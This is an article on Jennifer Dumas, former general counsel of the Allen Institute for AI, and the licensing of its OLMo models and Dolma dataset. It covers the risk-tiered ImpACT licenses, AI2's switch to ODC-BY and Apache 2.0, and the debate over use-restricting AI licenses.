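# Jennifer Dumas on licensing and open release at the Allen Institute for AI

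## Jennifer Dumas and the legal side of open AI release

Jennifer Dumas is the former general counsel of the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. AI2 builds language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word, and gives away both the models and the text used to train them. Most developers who release a model do not release its training text. As head of legal affairs, Dumas was responsible for the terms of AI2's releases, which set out what people may do with the files they download. She also led the project that produced AI2's 2023 ImpACT licenses, a family of licenses for AI.

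Dumas began in the New York office of Paul, Weiss, Rifkind, Wharton & Garrison, a large corporate law firm, and later became vice president of legal at Chef Software, a maker of open-source tools for managing servers. According to her Practising Law Institute faculty biography, *Jennifer Dumas*, she was Chef's chief legal adviser from its first commercial deal through seven years of fast growth. She then moved to AI2.

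Dumas had left AI2 by late 2026. Seattle University School of Law's *Jennifer Dumas*, her adjunct professor profile, lists her as senior lead counsel, commercial, at Apollo.io, a sales software company, and puts AI2 among her earlier posts. Two speaker biographies, one from PLI and the other, *Jennifer Dumas*, from the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), still list her as AI2's general counsel. The law school's profile is undated but almost certainly the latest of the three. Dumas took her law degree in 1998, and the profile credits her with nearly thirty years of experience, compared with over twenty in PLI's biography and over 25 in NACD's. None of the three gives the date she left.

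### AI2, OLMo and Dolma

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded AI2 in 2014. AI2's *Response to Notice of Inquiry and Request for Comments* (2023), a letter to the US Copyright Office that Dumas co-signed, gives the institute's mission as "conducting high-impact AI research and engineering in service of the common good". AI2 had over 200 researchers and engineers at the time. Its legal department is much smaller. In *Legal Counsel*, a spring 2026 job advertisement from Ai2 (as the institute now writes its name), the team describes itself as three lawyers and one contracts and procurement manager. Dumas's colleagues there included David Atkinson and Crystal Nam, both legal counsel, who share most of the credits discussed below. A 2025 Ai2 advertisement for an AI counsel lists duties such as preparing data licenses, writing templates for releases, and translating between legal and technical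 requirements.

Others behind the releases have also left. Ali Farhadi, the chief executive who signed the letter with Dumas, stepped down in 2026. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* reported that he was joining Microsoft with Hannaneh Hajishirzi, who led work on OLMo.

OLMo, short for Open Language Model, is AI2's family of models. AI2 began building it in March 2023 and released the first versions in February 2024, the largest with about seven billion weights. Weights are the numbers that make up the model, and at the start of training they predict badly. Software hides words in a real document, has the model guess them, and adjusts the weights after wrong guesses, until they hold a statistical approximation of the whole collection of text. *Accelerating the Science of Language Models* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the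 seven-billion-weight OLMo averages 69.3 on eight standard tests, against 70.5 for the version of Meta's Llama 2 of the same size. So AI2 was giving away a model that was competitive for its size, though very small by 2026 standards.

Dolma is the collection of text used to train the first OLMo. It holds about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in more than four billion documents. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes reducing some 200 terabytes of raw text to 11. Roughly four fifths of the tokens come from Common Crawl, a regularly updated copy of the public web, and the rest from computer code, Reddit posts, scientific papers, old books and Wikipedia. AI2 first published Dolma in August 2023, half a year before the model.

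AI Engineer's *Allen Institute for AI (Ai2); Interconnects.ai* reports AI2's own August 2026 count of more than 50 million downloads of its models and datasets since spring 2024. That count covers much more than OLMo and Dolma, and downloads are a weak measure of use. Still, AI2's license terms apply to many people who will never speak to its lawyers.

### What Dumas has said, signed and co-written

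Dumas's own words on licensing in the public record consist of three remarks in GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI takes new approach to managing AI risks*, published in the summer of 2023, shortly after AI2 launched the ImpACT licenses. She thought the innovative part of the project was "the safety measures and decision points we've built in throughout the development process". She hoped other people would rewrite the license to fit their own value judgments. She also thought licensing by risk might work outside OLMo, "possibly even outside of AI".

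These remarks are typical of a launch week, friendly to the project and short on detail, and none of them addresses copyright or personal data. GeekWire names Dumas as the project lead but credits the original idea to Alvaro Herrasti, an AI2 researcher who pitched a "software license for the common good" at an internal hackathon in 2022. AI2's summary of the licenses attributes the drafting to a group from its legal, ethics and research staff, so it would be a mistake to read any given clause as her personal view.

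The letter to the Copyright Office, dated October 30, 2023, is the closest thing to a statement of Dumas's views. Eight people signed it by name and title: Farhadi, the three lawyers (Dumas, Atkinson and Nam), the policy director Nicole DeCario, and the researchers Chris Callison-Burch, Kyle Lo and Luca Soldaini. Its main argument is that training a model on copyrighted text should presumptively count as fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Because Dumas signed it as general counsel, she can fairly be held to that position. The wording can't be attributed to her specifically, because the signatories write as "we" throughout and nobody has said who drafted which part.

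One passage in the letter is slightly at odds with Dumas's remarks to GeekWire. The signatories object to website owners adding a "NoAI" tag to work already under a Creative Commons license, and they cite Creative Commons' warning that modified licenses confuse users. About two months earlier, Dumas had been inviting people to modify her ImpACT licenses. The two positions can be reconciled, since writing your own license is different from adding a tag to someone else's, but the warning also applies to modified versions of ImpACT. It is unknown whether she saw a tension between them.

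The Dolma paper has 36 authors, and an appendix sets out who did what. According to the appendix, Atkinson, Dumas, Nam and the researcher Jesse Dodge led most of the work on licensing and release policy. That work covered researching data licenses, deciding the risk level of the training data, and defining the release policy. Lo and Soldaini gave feedback, handled the technical side of the release, and discussed with the lawyers which sources of text to use. Another researcher, Nathan Lambert, managed communications.

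This is the most specific evidence of Dumas's part in any of the releases, and even here she is one of four people. According to the same appendix, Dolma's project meetings and message channels were open to everyone at AI2, and the team often made major decisions there, with exceptions for a few topics such as funding and legal matters. Although the project was unusually open about its data, outsiders can see its legal reasoning mostly through the published results.

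The OLMo paper lists 43 authors, again including all three lawyers. Dumas's authorship is good evidence that she worked on the project, but readers can infer little from it about whether she holds any particular opinion in the text.

Her talks add almost nothing to this. Seattle University School of Law describes her as a frequent speaker on open source licensing, artificial intelligence, contract drafting and start-up law, and her biographies at PLI and NACD suggest the same. Neither of those biographies names a talk or reports anything she said in one. For the years after 2023, her views have to be inferred from papers she co-wrote, which are weak evidence of whether or how she changed her mind.

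### Releasing weights and releasing data

A developer who releases a model's weights posts the files where anyone can download them, and then has little control over the model. A company that keeps its model behind a website can turn users away, block particular requests and watch for abuse. The Copyright Office letter lists all three as things a surrounding system can do. None of these controls work on a copy running on someone else's machine, where the new owner can also retrain the model for other purposes. The developer is left with the license and any safeguards built into the model before release.

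Axios' *Allen Institute CEO* (2024) compares AI2 with Meta, which shares code and sometimes weights, while AI2 also publishes all of its training data. Releasing a corpus changes the legal position because it consists largely of other people's writing.

A developer who trains a model in private makes copies of works for internal use, but one who publishes the training corpus also distributes copies to the public. US copyright law treats reproducing and distributing a work as separate rights of the owner, so a legal argument that justifies the training may not justify the distribution.

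The other is that people can inspect the training data. An author who suspects that a closed model was trained on her novel has to infer it from the model's output. Soldaini and colleagues describe outsiders doing this sort of "data archeology" on OpenAI's GPT-4, with one group getting it to generate sequences from copyrighted books. Anyone with enough storage can search Dolma directly for a book, a name or a phone number, which makes the corpus useful to claimants as well as researchers.

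AI2 took this seriously enough to change the data. It generally tried to copy other developers' recipes so that research on Dolma would carry over to their models. But it left out Books3, a large collection of books that Meta had used in training its first LLaMA model, because Books3 was at the center of lawsuits over copyrighted material. AI2 also masked or removed the email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers it found, a step hardly discussed in earlier recipes. Soldaini and colleagues attribute both choices to the demands of working in the open, and they say AI2 masked or removed the personal information because of the risks of releasing the data.

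Withholding the training data protects a developer only partly, though. Meta described the sources of LLaMA's corpus but never published the corpus itself, and authors still sued over Books3. Models can also repeat personal details from their training data, so releasing only the weights may still expose some of what publishing the corpus would. Withholding the data probably makes the most difference for a developer whose data nobody could inspect unless it was published.

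### What a license does

A license is permission with conditions. Copyright law forbids most copying without the owner's consent. A public license gives that consent in advance to anyone who follows its terms. Someone who breaks the terms may lose that permission and infringe the copyright. Programmers have shared code on this basis for decades. The organizers of a panel at Open Source Summit Europe (2026) called this approach a "simple, elegant legal hack" and asked whether it still works for AI.

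A license that relies on copyright may not work for model weights, because weights are numbers that a machine computed and it is unsettled whether anyone owns a copyright in them. A license can instead rely on contract, which doesn't require copyright. Under AI2's *ImpACT License High Risk* (2024), for instance, anyone who downloads or even accesses the material agrees to the terms. But a contract generally binds only the person who agreed to it, so someone who gets the files second-hand may not be bound. This is why some licenses require each user to impose the same restrictions on the next, which lawyers call a flow-down.

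AI2 did not write the web pages in its Dolma corpus, and it cannot license rights it does not have. It can license its own contribution, such as the selection and arrangement. Dolma's current license, the Open Data Commons Attribution License (ODC-BY), covers databases and does not affect any rights in the individual items. A company that downloads Dolma therefore has AI2's permission to use the collection, but must still decide for itself how to handle any rights held by a novelist or newspaper whose page is included.

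ODC-BY is a permissive license, which means it allows almost any use in return for light duties such as crediting the source. Apache 2.0, which covers OLMo's code and weights, is also permissive. It gives the same permission to a linguist studying grammar and a contractor building a military surveillance tool.

Some developers find that hard to accept, and they can choose a license with use-based restrictions. The best known are the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which typically let people use and modify a model freely except for a list of forbidden purposes that also applies to later users. Given the loss of control described above, a developer may want such a license if it is one of the few ways left to influence how the model is used after release. But every later user has to read the list and judge whether a project violates it, and the standard definition of open source rules out restrictions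 on fields of use. The debate continues, and the possible topics for FOSDEM's *Panel*, a 2025 session at a European open-source conference, included whether there is any reason to tolerate use restrictions in AI models.

AI2 has tried both kinds of license. It first released Dolma in August 2023 under an ImpACT license, which AI2 designed itself. ImpACT licenses restrict use, and their permissions depend on how risky AI2 judges the material to be.

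## The ImpACT licenses: permissions set by risk

The ImpACT licenses grew out of Alvaro Herrasti's 2022 hackathon pitch and launched in the summer of 2023, with Dumas leading the project. The name comes from four values AI2 claims: impact, accountability, collaboration and transparency. In its August newsletter, AI2 (2023) explained the timing by saying that regulation could help prevent harmful uses of AI but would take a while, and that AI2 wanted to know what institutions could do in the meantime.

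In March 2023, between the pitch and the launch, AI2 hosted a legal research project with BigScience (an open collaboration that had built a large language model), the RAIL Initiative and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. The project brief, BigScience and AI2's *BigScience & AI2 Legal Hackathon* (2023), called for law students to do about 50 hours of research each, some of it on standard wording for use restrictions. The brief also raised the question of what counts as a "derivative work" of training data, and described the legal relationship between data and models as still very much debated. It is unclear whether the students' memos influenced ImpACT, but AI2 evidently knew the question was unsettled before it published licenses that depend on the answer.

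### Licensing by risk

An ImpACT license bases its terms on how much harm the material could do, and the same terms then apply whether the material is a dataset or a model. Lawyers usually write a license for one kind of thing, such as software or a database, but Dumas told GeekWire that her team "sort of flipped how we thought about it". GeekWire gives the example of public data and health data. A conventional license might treat them alike because both are datasets, although the health data could do far more damage if misused.

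Her remark about safety measures and decision points "throughout the development process" is harder to match to the legal text, because a license only takes effect once somebody gets the files. She probably meant the steps around the license. AI2 has to rate an artifact (its word for a dataset or model, but not code) before releasing it, and users have to report on what they make with it before releasing the result. These steps force people to stop and think. When she spoke, nobody could know whether they prevented harm, because AI2 was still planning to use the licenses for the first time.

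AI2 assigns the risk tier itself. According to GeekWire, a group of lawyers, ethicists and scientists makes the assessment. The licenses contain no criteria for it, so in practice AI2's choice of license determines an artifact's tier, and users who disagree with the rating can't cite anything in the text to challenge it.

AI2's current low-risk license, *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024), is version 2.0. It took effect on January 8, 2024, as did the current high-risk license. Version 1.0 of the medium-risk license, which initially covered Dolma, appears in *hongxi*, a set of changes to Dolma's files proposed by the Hugging Face user maike8888.

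| | Low risk (version 2.0) | Medium risk (version 1.0) | High risk (version 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the artifact and make derivatives internally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Share the artifact unchanged | Yes, with conditions | No | No |
| Share derivatives | Yes, with conditions | Yes, with conditions | No |
| Report before releasing a derivative | Yes, to AI2 | Yes, to the public | Not applicable |
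| Rights in derivatives | Licensee owns them | Licensee owns them, but must hand them to AI2 after a breach | AI2 reserves them |

The tiers differ mainly in what people may pass on. The high-risk and low-risk licenses forbid the same uses, so someone who downloads a high-risk model may use it internally for anything a low-risk license would allow. Limiting sharing makes some sense, since sharing is how material reaches people AI2 has never dealt with, but it does little to stop a dangerous user who gets the model directly from AI2. AI2 also counts offering a model through a website as sharing, even if the user receives no files.

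The ownership terms for derivatives vary more than one would expect from a scale of risk. Low-risk licensees own their derivatives as long as they comply with the license. Under the high-risk license, AI2 "retains" all rights in any derivatives the user creates, which is an odd verb for something that doesn't exist yet. In the more conventional medium-risk text, a licensee in breach promises to transfer and assign the derivative to AI2. The high-risk text also refers several times to "this MR Agreement", meaning the medium-risk one, so AI2's drafters presumably adapted it from that license and didn't correct every reference.

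### Conditions on use and sharing

Under the flow-down requirement, a licensee who shares material must write AI2's use restrictions into an enforceable agreement with the recipient. AI2 says it intends the restrictions to keep applying each time the material is passed on. The licensee must also keep existing copyright notices, describe any changes prominently, include a copy of the license, and credit AI2 in set wording.

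The restrictions are in an attachment called Exhibit A. It forbids six kinds of use:

- military weapons and nuclear proliferation
- military surveillance, including research on it
- generating or spreading content without a clear statement that a machine wrote the text
- real-time biometric identification by law enforcement in public places
- fully automated decisions without a human in the loop
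- predictive justice, policing, immigration or asylum work, such as predicting that a person will commit a crime

Exhibit A also records an "expectation" that nobody will use the material for academic dishonesty. AI2 didn't include this among the six prohibitions, and it's unclear what happens if someone ignores it.

Some of these restrictions would prohibit ordinary behavior. A novelist who drafts a paragraph with the model and publishes it unlabeled seems to violate the rule on machine-written text. Version 1.0 banned automated decisions outright, which, read literally, would include a spam filter that deletes messages by itself. Version 2.0 allows such systems if the user does the required diligence and builds in safeguards that meet industry best practices. That's more workable, but the rule is less clear, and people can disagree about whether a system complies.

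AI2's choice of restrictions was also somewhat unusual. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) compared 77 clauses from seven licenses, including ImpACT, and found that almost all the licenses had clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. ImpACT's Exhibit A has no separate ban on discrimination or disinformation. Version 2.0 mentions bias and misinformation only as examples of harms that safeguards on automated decisions should prevent. The duty to obey the law is in the main text.

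### Derivative Impact Reports

Anyone who wants to release a derivative of low- or medium-risk material must first report on it. AI2's plain-language summary of the licenses compares the report to a quick version of a model card, the short document in which developers describe a model's purpose and limits. The report should take a few minutes to complete.

AI2's *Derivative Impact Report Form* requires the full legal name of a person or institution and doesn't accept aliases. This could put off hobbyists who publish under pseudonyms. A project that produces both a model derivative and a data derivative needs two reports. According to GeekWire, the reports cover topics including intended uses, funding sources, energy consumption and the origin of the data.

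The duty is heavier for medium-risk material. Under version 1.0, the licensee must publish the report with no paywall, account or other barrier, and update it after any material change. For low-risk material, the licensee only has to send the information to AI2, which may publish it, and to make a good-faith effort to tell users what the derivative is for. AI2 said it planned to show the reports on its website. It was relying on licensees to fill them in honestly, and the licenses don't provide for anyone to check them.

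High-risk licensees file no reports because they are not allowed to release anything. AI2 therefore can't learn from the reports how people use the material it considers most dangerous.

Under the legal text, users complete the reports after they have the license and AI2 has rated the artifact's risk. GeekWire is probably mistaken in saying that users complete them while getting a license and that AI2 uses them to rate risk. The reports might still inform later ratings.

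A company's lawyers might well advise against publishing a report, because admitting where data came from invites lawsuits. AI2 tried to reduce that fear with a clause that immediately ends a licensee's own ImpACT license if they sue someone over information in that person's report. The lawsuit can still go ahead, so GeekWire's term for this, a "liability exemption", is too generous. A novelist who finds her book in a report but never downloaded anything from AI2 has no license to lose. The clause also leaves AI2 free to sue over a report. It mostly deters other developers who use the same material, and they are probably not the plaintiffs a cautious lawyer worries about most.

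### What happens after a breach

For other serious breaches, AI2 must send a written notice and give the licensee 30 days to fix the problem. If the licensee doesn't fix it, AI2 can end the license, and the licensee must then delete the artifact. Under version 2.0, the licensee must also stop using any derivatives that violate Exhibit A. Version 1.0 of the medium-risk license required the licensee to stop using all derivatives.

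If the breach was a forbidden use, AI2 may also name the violator publicly. The licensee authorizes AI2 to post a notice, but AI2 has no duty to post one or to keep a list. The legal researcher Ramya Chandrasekhar, in *New licensing initiatives for AI training data*, describes this as a public registry of violators, which is more than the text provides for. Naming may be the most practical penalty in the licenses, because AI2 can do it without going to court, and it is uncertain whether a court would enforce the restrictions. But AI2 first has to find out about the violation, and it relies largely on other people to notice.

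Version 2.0 also made long projects easier to plan, because the license version a user accepted now continues to apply to what that user downloaded. Under version 1.0, AI2 could change the terms without notice, and continuing to use the material counted as agreeing to the changes.

### One dataset under three licenses

Suppose a university lab downloads a dataset of web text from AI2, keeps only the biology articles, and trains a new model on them. The lab wants to publish the filtered dataset and the model.

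The filtered dataset is the easier part, because AI2 counts all modifications of its data as derivatives. The low-risk license lets the lab publish it with the restrictions, notices and report described above. The medium-risk license does too, if the lab makes the report public. The high-risk license doesn't, and even sending the file to a co-author at another university would count as sharing. The lab could probably still publish its filtering script, which is its own code. A colleague who accepted AI2's terms and downloaded the original dataset could then run the script to rebuild the filtered version.

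The text inside the dataset may carry its own terms. On Dolma's Hugging Face page, in *Compatibility of ImpACT MR license with wikipedia, project gutenberg etc*, the user hac541309 asked whether AI2 could redistribute Wikipedia under an ImpACT license. Wikipedia's license is copyleft, meaning that adaptations must carry the same license, and it doesn't let people add restrictions. If the lab's biology articles came from Wikipedia, it would have the same problem, because AI2's flow-down requires it to add restrictions. One fix is to exclude such material from the ImpACT terms. For one low-risk dataset, Hugging Face displays a notice that those terms cover every subset except those listed under other licenses.

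AI2's own documents conflict on how to treat the model. AI2's summary lists "a model trained on some or all of our data" as an example of a data derivative. On that reading, the lab's model comes with the same duties as the filtered dataset.

The legal text is narrower, covering only modifications of the data and "derivative works" made from it that are "considered copyrighted works" under US law. A model is not a modified copy of a dataset, so it would have to meet the copyright test, which looks difficult. Whether anyone owns a copyright in the weights is unsettled. Even if someone does, a derivative work is roughly one that recasts or adapts an earlier work, and AI2's own contribution to a web corpus is mostly the selection and arrangement. Calling the lab's model an adaptation of that would be a stretch.

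AI2's definition of model derivatives, by contrast, expressly includes another model trained on text that AI2's model generated, if the aim is to make the new model perform similarly. So the drafters knew how to write training into a definition, but they didn't do so for data. Oddly, a lab that trains on AI2's dataset may not be bound, even though a lab that trains on the output of AI2's model is clearly meant to be.

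This was probably an oversight, since AI2 explains in the summary that it "intentionally defined it broadly" to cover kinds of derivative that nobody had thought of yet. The mismatch was already in version 1.0 of the medium-risk license, which has the same copyright-based wording, and AI2 didn't fix it in the January 2024 revision.

In a dispute, the lab would have the better argument, because the summary directs readers to the full legal text for decisions and courts often read unclear standard terms against whoever wrote them. A judge who found the definition ambiguous might still consider the summary as evidence of what AI2 meant.

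How much this matters depends on the tier. For a low-risk dataset, the dispute is only over some notices, a report and a flow-down clause, so a cautious lab would just comply. Medium risk adds the public report. With a high-risk dataset, if the model is a derivative, the lab can't share it with anyone outside and AI2 reserves the rights in it; otherwise the lab can publish it on whatever terms it likes. A sensible lab would write to AI2 before spending money on training.

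On either reading, the lab itself may not train a model for a forbidden purpose, since AI2 lists training among the restricted uses of its data. But if the model isn't a derivative, the lab has no duty to pass the restrictions on to the model's users.

### Sharing a modified copy

Under the medium-risk license, the lab may not repost the original dataset, but it may post a modified copy, and the license sets no minimum for how much has to change. Deleting a single document from Dolma would produce a modified dataset.

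AI2 partly addresses this with a clause that forbids circumventing the license, and a court would probably treat deleting a single document as circumvention. It is harder to object to a lab that removes duplicates for honest research and publishes the result, even though most of the original text might remain.

The ban means that anyone who wants the exact original has to get it from AI2. To download Dolma under the medium-risk license, people had to give their name, organization, location and email address, describe their intended use, and tick three boxes. Access was then automatic, so nobody at AI2 judged the answers first. An AI2 model released as medium risk has the same arrangement on Hugging Face. The form gave AI2 contact details for each of these users and a direct agreement with them.

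People who get a modified copy from the lab never see that form. The lab has to pass on Exhibit A but not the ban on resharing, so its recipients can apparently repost the modified copy unchanged. Version 1.0 also included derivatives in its definition of an artifact, so the license, read literally, both forbade and allowed sharing the same file. The definition in the low- and high-risk texts of version 2.0 no longer has this flaw.

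So the ban is better understood as a way to register users than to contain a dataset. Registration may have been a reasonable aim for medium-risk material, but AI2 could have required it without a rule that users can so easily satisfy by changing the file.

### Adapting the license

Dumas's remarks to GeekWire show that she wanted other people to adapt the license to "their own value judgments". AI2 planned to publish templates so that other developers could use the licenses. Its online guide, *license selection*, includes a license for "low risk AI artifacts" that appears to be one of the ImpACT licenses. The guide also includes an intellectual property lawyer's argument against responsible-use licensing in general.

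The design is fairly easy to adapt. Because the restrictions are in a separate attachment, a hospital could replace them with its own list and keep the tiers and the reports.

McDuff and colleagues argue that licenses with use restrictions need standardization, because many slightly different versions confuse users and make the restrictions less effective. One developer they interviewed had avoided modifying an existing license because people would struggle to tell the versions apart. They interviewed only four developers, which is thin evidence, but the worry is practical because someone who combines three datasets under three custom lists of restrictions has to comply with all of them.

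Their proposal leaves some room for people to choose their own values, as Dumas wanted. They accept that some fields, such as medicine, need their own restrictions, and suggest that developers build licenses from standard clauses with the help of software. People could then choose their values and still use tested wording, which would be easier to defend than freely rewriting the whole license.

Many developers wanted use restrictions. In January 2024, McDuff and colleagues counted 41,700 model repositories on Hugging Face under RAIL licenses, about 24% of those that had a license. Those developers had mostly chosen a family of licenses that was already well known. The ImpACT licenses were new and required more of developers, with three tiers and a reporting duty.

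Chandrasekhar is more sympathetic to having a variety of licenses. She accepts that their growing number creates problems of compatibility and enforcement, but thinks it also helps communities spell out what they want in return for their data. Her slides from February 2026 still listed ImpACT among the alternatives to conventional licenses (Chandrasekhar, 2026). The only use of ImpACT she describes in her talk is AI2's own, for Dolma, but AI2 had stopped using it for Dolma in April 2024. AI2 announced the change in *Making a switch* (2024) and told people who had put an ImpACT license on their own derivatives of Dolma that they could keep it or choose another.

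## Why Dolma and OLMo ended up under permissive licenses

AI2 released Dolma in August 2023 under an ImpACT license as a medium-risk artifact, so people had to give their contact details and describe their intended use before downloading the corpus. In February 2024, AI2 released OLMo, the model it had trained on Dolma, under Apache 2.0, without requiring registration or reports or forbidding any uses. It moved Dolma to ODC-BY on April 15, 2024.

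AI2 therefore dropped restrictions on the model about two months before it dropped them on the data. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) reverse this order in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, writing that Dolma's new license "enabled" the Apache release. The dates rule that out, and AI2 didn't need the change anyway, because a license binds the people who receive the material. AI2's own terms never stopped it from training on Dolma and releasing the result under any terms it chose.

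During those two months, the restrictions on Dolma achieved little. A contractor building a military surveillance tool could not train a model on Dolma but could download and use OLMo instead. A university that trained its own model on Dolma had to work out whether the model was a derivative that needed a public report. AI2 didn't mention this mismatch when it changed Dolma's license, but it would have been hard to defend for long.

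AI2 could also have released OLMo under its milder low-risk license, which it had revised only weeks before the model came out. That license would have let anyone share the model and build on it, as long as they avoided the forbidden uses and submitted a short report. It is unclear why AI2 revised the license and then didn't use it for its most important model.

### What changed under ODC-BY

ODC-BY lets anyone use, copy, modify and distribute Dolma, and make new works from all or a substantial part of it. AI2 explained that anyone who redistributes Dolma or a derivative must include a notice that the material came from Dolma, but can license the derivative differently. A company could filter the corpus and sell the result on its own terms as long as it gave credit.

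The university lab that wants to publish only the biology articles now has to include a credit line, but no longer has to file a public report or pass on the earlier license's terms. The lab can also repost the whole corpus, which the medium-risk license forbade. As a result, AI2 can no longer track who has Dolma, since people can get an exact copy from someone else.

ODC-BY does not change the rights in the individual texts, so it suits a web corpus better than ImpACT did. Under ImpACT, AI2 had attached use restrictions to a collection of mostly other people's text, and a Hugging Face user had asked whether it could restrict the use of Wikipedia's text this way. The switch to ODC-BY mostly resolves that question, because AI2 no longer adds restrictions that could conflict with Wikipedia's terms.

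People who already had Dolma could use it under the new license without downloading it again. Those who had put ImpACT terms on a derivative could keep them, so some restrictions may have remained after AI2's decision. If a lab kept the terms on its filtered dataset, people who received that dataset still had to follow them, even though they could download the original corpus from AI2 without those restrictions.

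### Did researchers need more flexible terms?

AI2 said it made the switch because feedback from researchers had shown that "creative uses" of Dolma needed a more flexible license. Some researchers were using Dolma to predict what data closed models had trained on, and others to train multilingual models or look for ways to train with less computing power.

The medium-risk license didn't forbid any of these uses. A researcher could study Dolma to make guesses about a closed model and publish the findings without sharing any of the data. A researcher could also train a multilingual model, but releasing it meant deciding whether AI2's definition of a derivative covered it. So AI2's reason is more convincing as a complaint that the license made these uses harder than as a complaint that it prohibited them. The added difficulty still matters, because a graduate student with a paper deadline may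 well choose another dataset rather than ask a lawyer what "derivative" means.

It is hard to say how common the problem was, because AI2 didn't publish the feedback or say how many people had complained. Its examples show that researchers were using Dolma in varied ways despite the license, but they are weak evidence that the old terms were working, since anyone the license put off would not appear among them.

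AI2 had already used a simpler license, ODC-BY, for peS2o, a collection of academic papers, and for its copy of C4, a well-known set of web pages. Both were also sources for Dolma and supplied about 232 billion of its 3,084 billion tokens, or 7.5%, according to the table of sources in AI2's 2023 letter to the Copyright Office. AI2 was therefore offering much of the same text on two sets of terms, and anyone who disliked Dolma's restrictions could get that part of the corpus without them.

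In the announcement, AI2 restated its commitment to responsible development and said it had removed personal information and hateful content, using tools it admitted were imperfect. These safeguards change the data itself, so they have some effect even if a user never reads the license.

### Would a stricter license have made OLMo safer?

Groeneveld and colleagues explain OLMo's permissive license in the OLMo paper's ethics statement. They accept that people might use the models in harmful ways, but argue that a stricter license "would not remove the overall risk in the field" because other developers had released comparable models under very permissive licenses over the previous year. They also argue that openness speeds up research on preventing harm, and that reusing a trained model saves the energy of training another.

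The claim about comparable models is fairly well supported. Groeneveld and colleagues compared the seven-billion-weight OLMo with six models of similar size, and four of them scored slightly higher on average. Not all of those were permissively licensed; Meta's Llama 2, for example, came with use restrictions. But the French company Mistral had already released the weights of Mixtral 8x7B, a much larger model, and McDuff and colleagues' 2025 paper lists Mistral among the developers whose licenses don't restrict use. Someone planning to generate spam or propaganda in early 2024 would have lost very little without access to OLMo.

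The argument that a stricter license "would not remove the overall risk" is weak, because no single developer's license could do that. A stricter license might still have reduced the risk slightly, if some users obeyed it and had no equally convenient alternative. And if every developer can excuse a permissive license by pointing to the others, permissive models will always be available and no developer will ever have a reason to add restrictions.

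The argument also depends on what else is available, so it doesn't show that use restrictions are a bad idea in general. By the same reasoning, a developer with a model far ahead of anything under a permissive license would have a better case for restricting it, but OLMo was not that far ahead.

The argument also fits Dolma less well. Groeneveld and colleagues themselves complain that developers often withhold training data even when they release a model, so Dolma had fewer substitutes than OLMo did. AI2 sensibly gave a different reason for relicensing Dolma.

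Training can make a model's ordinary behavior safer whatever its license. The original OLMo produced toxic text 81.4% of the time on ToxiGen, a test for such output. AI2 then trained it to follow instructions, and afterward on data, derived from other AI models, about which answers are better. The figure fell to 1.7%. But AI2 released both versions under Apache 2.0, so anyone who wanted the less restrained model could download it.

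AI2 published the Dolma announcement under its own name, and Dumas is one of the OLMo paper's many authors, so neither text can be taken as her personal explanation. She helped lead the work on Dolma's original license, so she may well have had a part in changing it, but AI2 didn't name the people who made that decision.

### What Dumas had already signed about enforcement

In the October 2023 Copyright Office letter, Dumas and her co-signatories write that despite efforts by AI2 and others, "there is no clear or agreed method to enforce" the restrictions in licenses like ImpACT. They add that going to court would not be enough to deter or reduce harm, and call for work on better ways to enforce the terms.

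AI2 had released Dolma under such a license only about two months earlier. Elsewhere in the letter, the signatories recommend ImpACT and RAIL as ways to limit harm when releasing data and models, so Dumas had not given up on ImpACT. The two positions are compatible. A restriction can be worth having even if it is hard to enforce, because a company's lawyers will often insist on following a license even when nobody is likely to sue.

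AI2's release of OLMo about three months after the letter was less consistent with it. The signatories propose several new considerations for courts deciding whether a model's output is fair use. One is whether the developer released the material under a responsible AI license with "meaningful and enforceable" restrictions. Another is whether a model comes with a responsible license, such as one that expressly prohibits foreseeable copyright violations in its output. AI2 released OLMo under Apache 2.0, which has no such restrictions, so neither consideration would count in its favor under the test it had proposed.

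Even an ImpACT license might not have earned the first of those points, because a court could reasonably doubt that use restrictions are "enforceable" if there is no agreed way to enforce them. The signatories don't address this problem. The proposal was for future law, and no court was applying it to OLMo, so AI2 lost little in practice by ignoring it.

### The case for restricting use

Danish Contractor and colleagues argued for use restrictions in their 2022 paper *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*. They proposed that developers use licenses to put existing guidelines on responsible AI into practice. Until then, a developer worried about misuse had mostly had to choose between releasing a model without restrictions and withholding it.

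McDuff and colleagues, including Contractor, add in a 2024 study that governments regulate slowly while developers release better models every month. A developer may also know about a weakness that a general law would miss. One of their examples is a translation system whose high error rate might be fine for recreational use but dangerous for medical or legal documents. Its developers are well placed to forbid those uses.

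The researchers counted 41,700 RAIL repositories on Hugging Face in January 2024, up from 209 in September 2022. This growth overstates how many developers independently decided to restrict use, because many repositories hold modified versions of someone else's model, which generally have to keep its RAIL restrictions. Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, had a license of this kind, and image generation was the most common category among the restricted models.

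RAIL was the second most common type of license by number of repositories but only fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons. Those three are standard licenses that many users already know.

### Objections to use restrictions

The lawyer Kate Downing argued in 2023 that AI licenses of this kind cannot be both open and responsible. The trade-off is visible in a sample clause against spreading "untrustworthy information, lies or propaganda", which *Behavioural use licensing won't fix the negative impacts of AI* (2022) quotes in its critique of Contractor and colleagues' proposal. A licensee who finds this happening by accident must put countermeasures in place, including human staff. A large company could perhaps do that, but a student who posts a modified model for free could not, and might disagree with the licensor about what counts as propaganda.

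Open source advocates object to Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) on principle. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the widely used GNU General Public License, believes people should be free to run software for any purpose. In April 2026 its licensing manager called RAIL licenses nonfree and unethical, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*. The foundation argues, in a summary reproduced in wxie's *RAIL* (2026), that opposing such licenses is itself a way to make software reduce social injustice.

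This objection would apply to ImpACT even if every restriction were clear and easy to enforce. It probably won't persuade someone who thinks preventing military surveillance matters more than letting people use a model however they like. But it has practical consequences for AI2, because a developer that wants the open source community to accept its models as open can't attach a list of forbidden uses.

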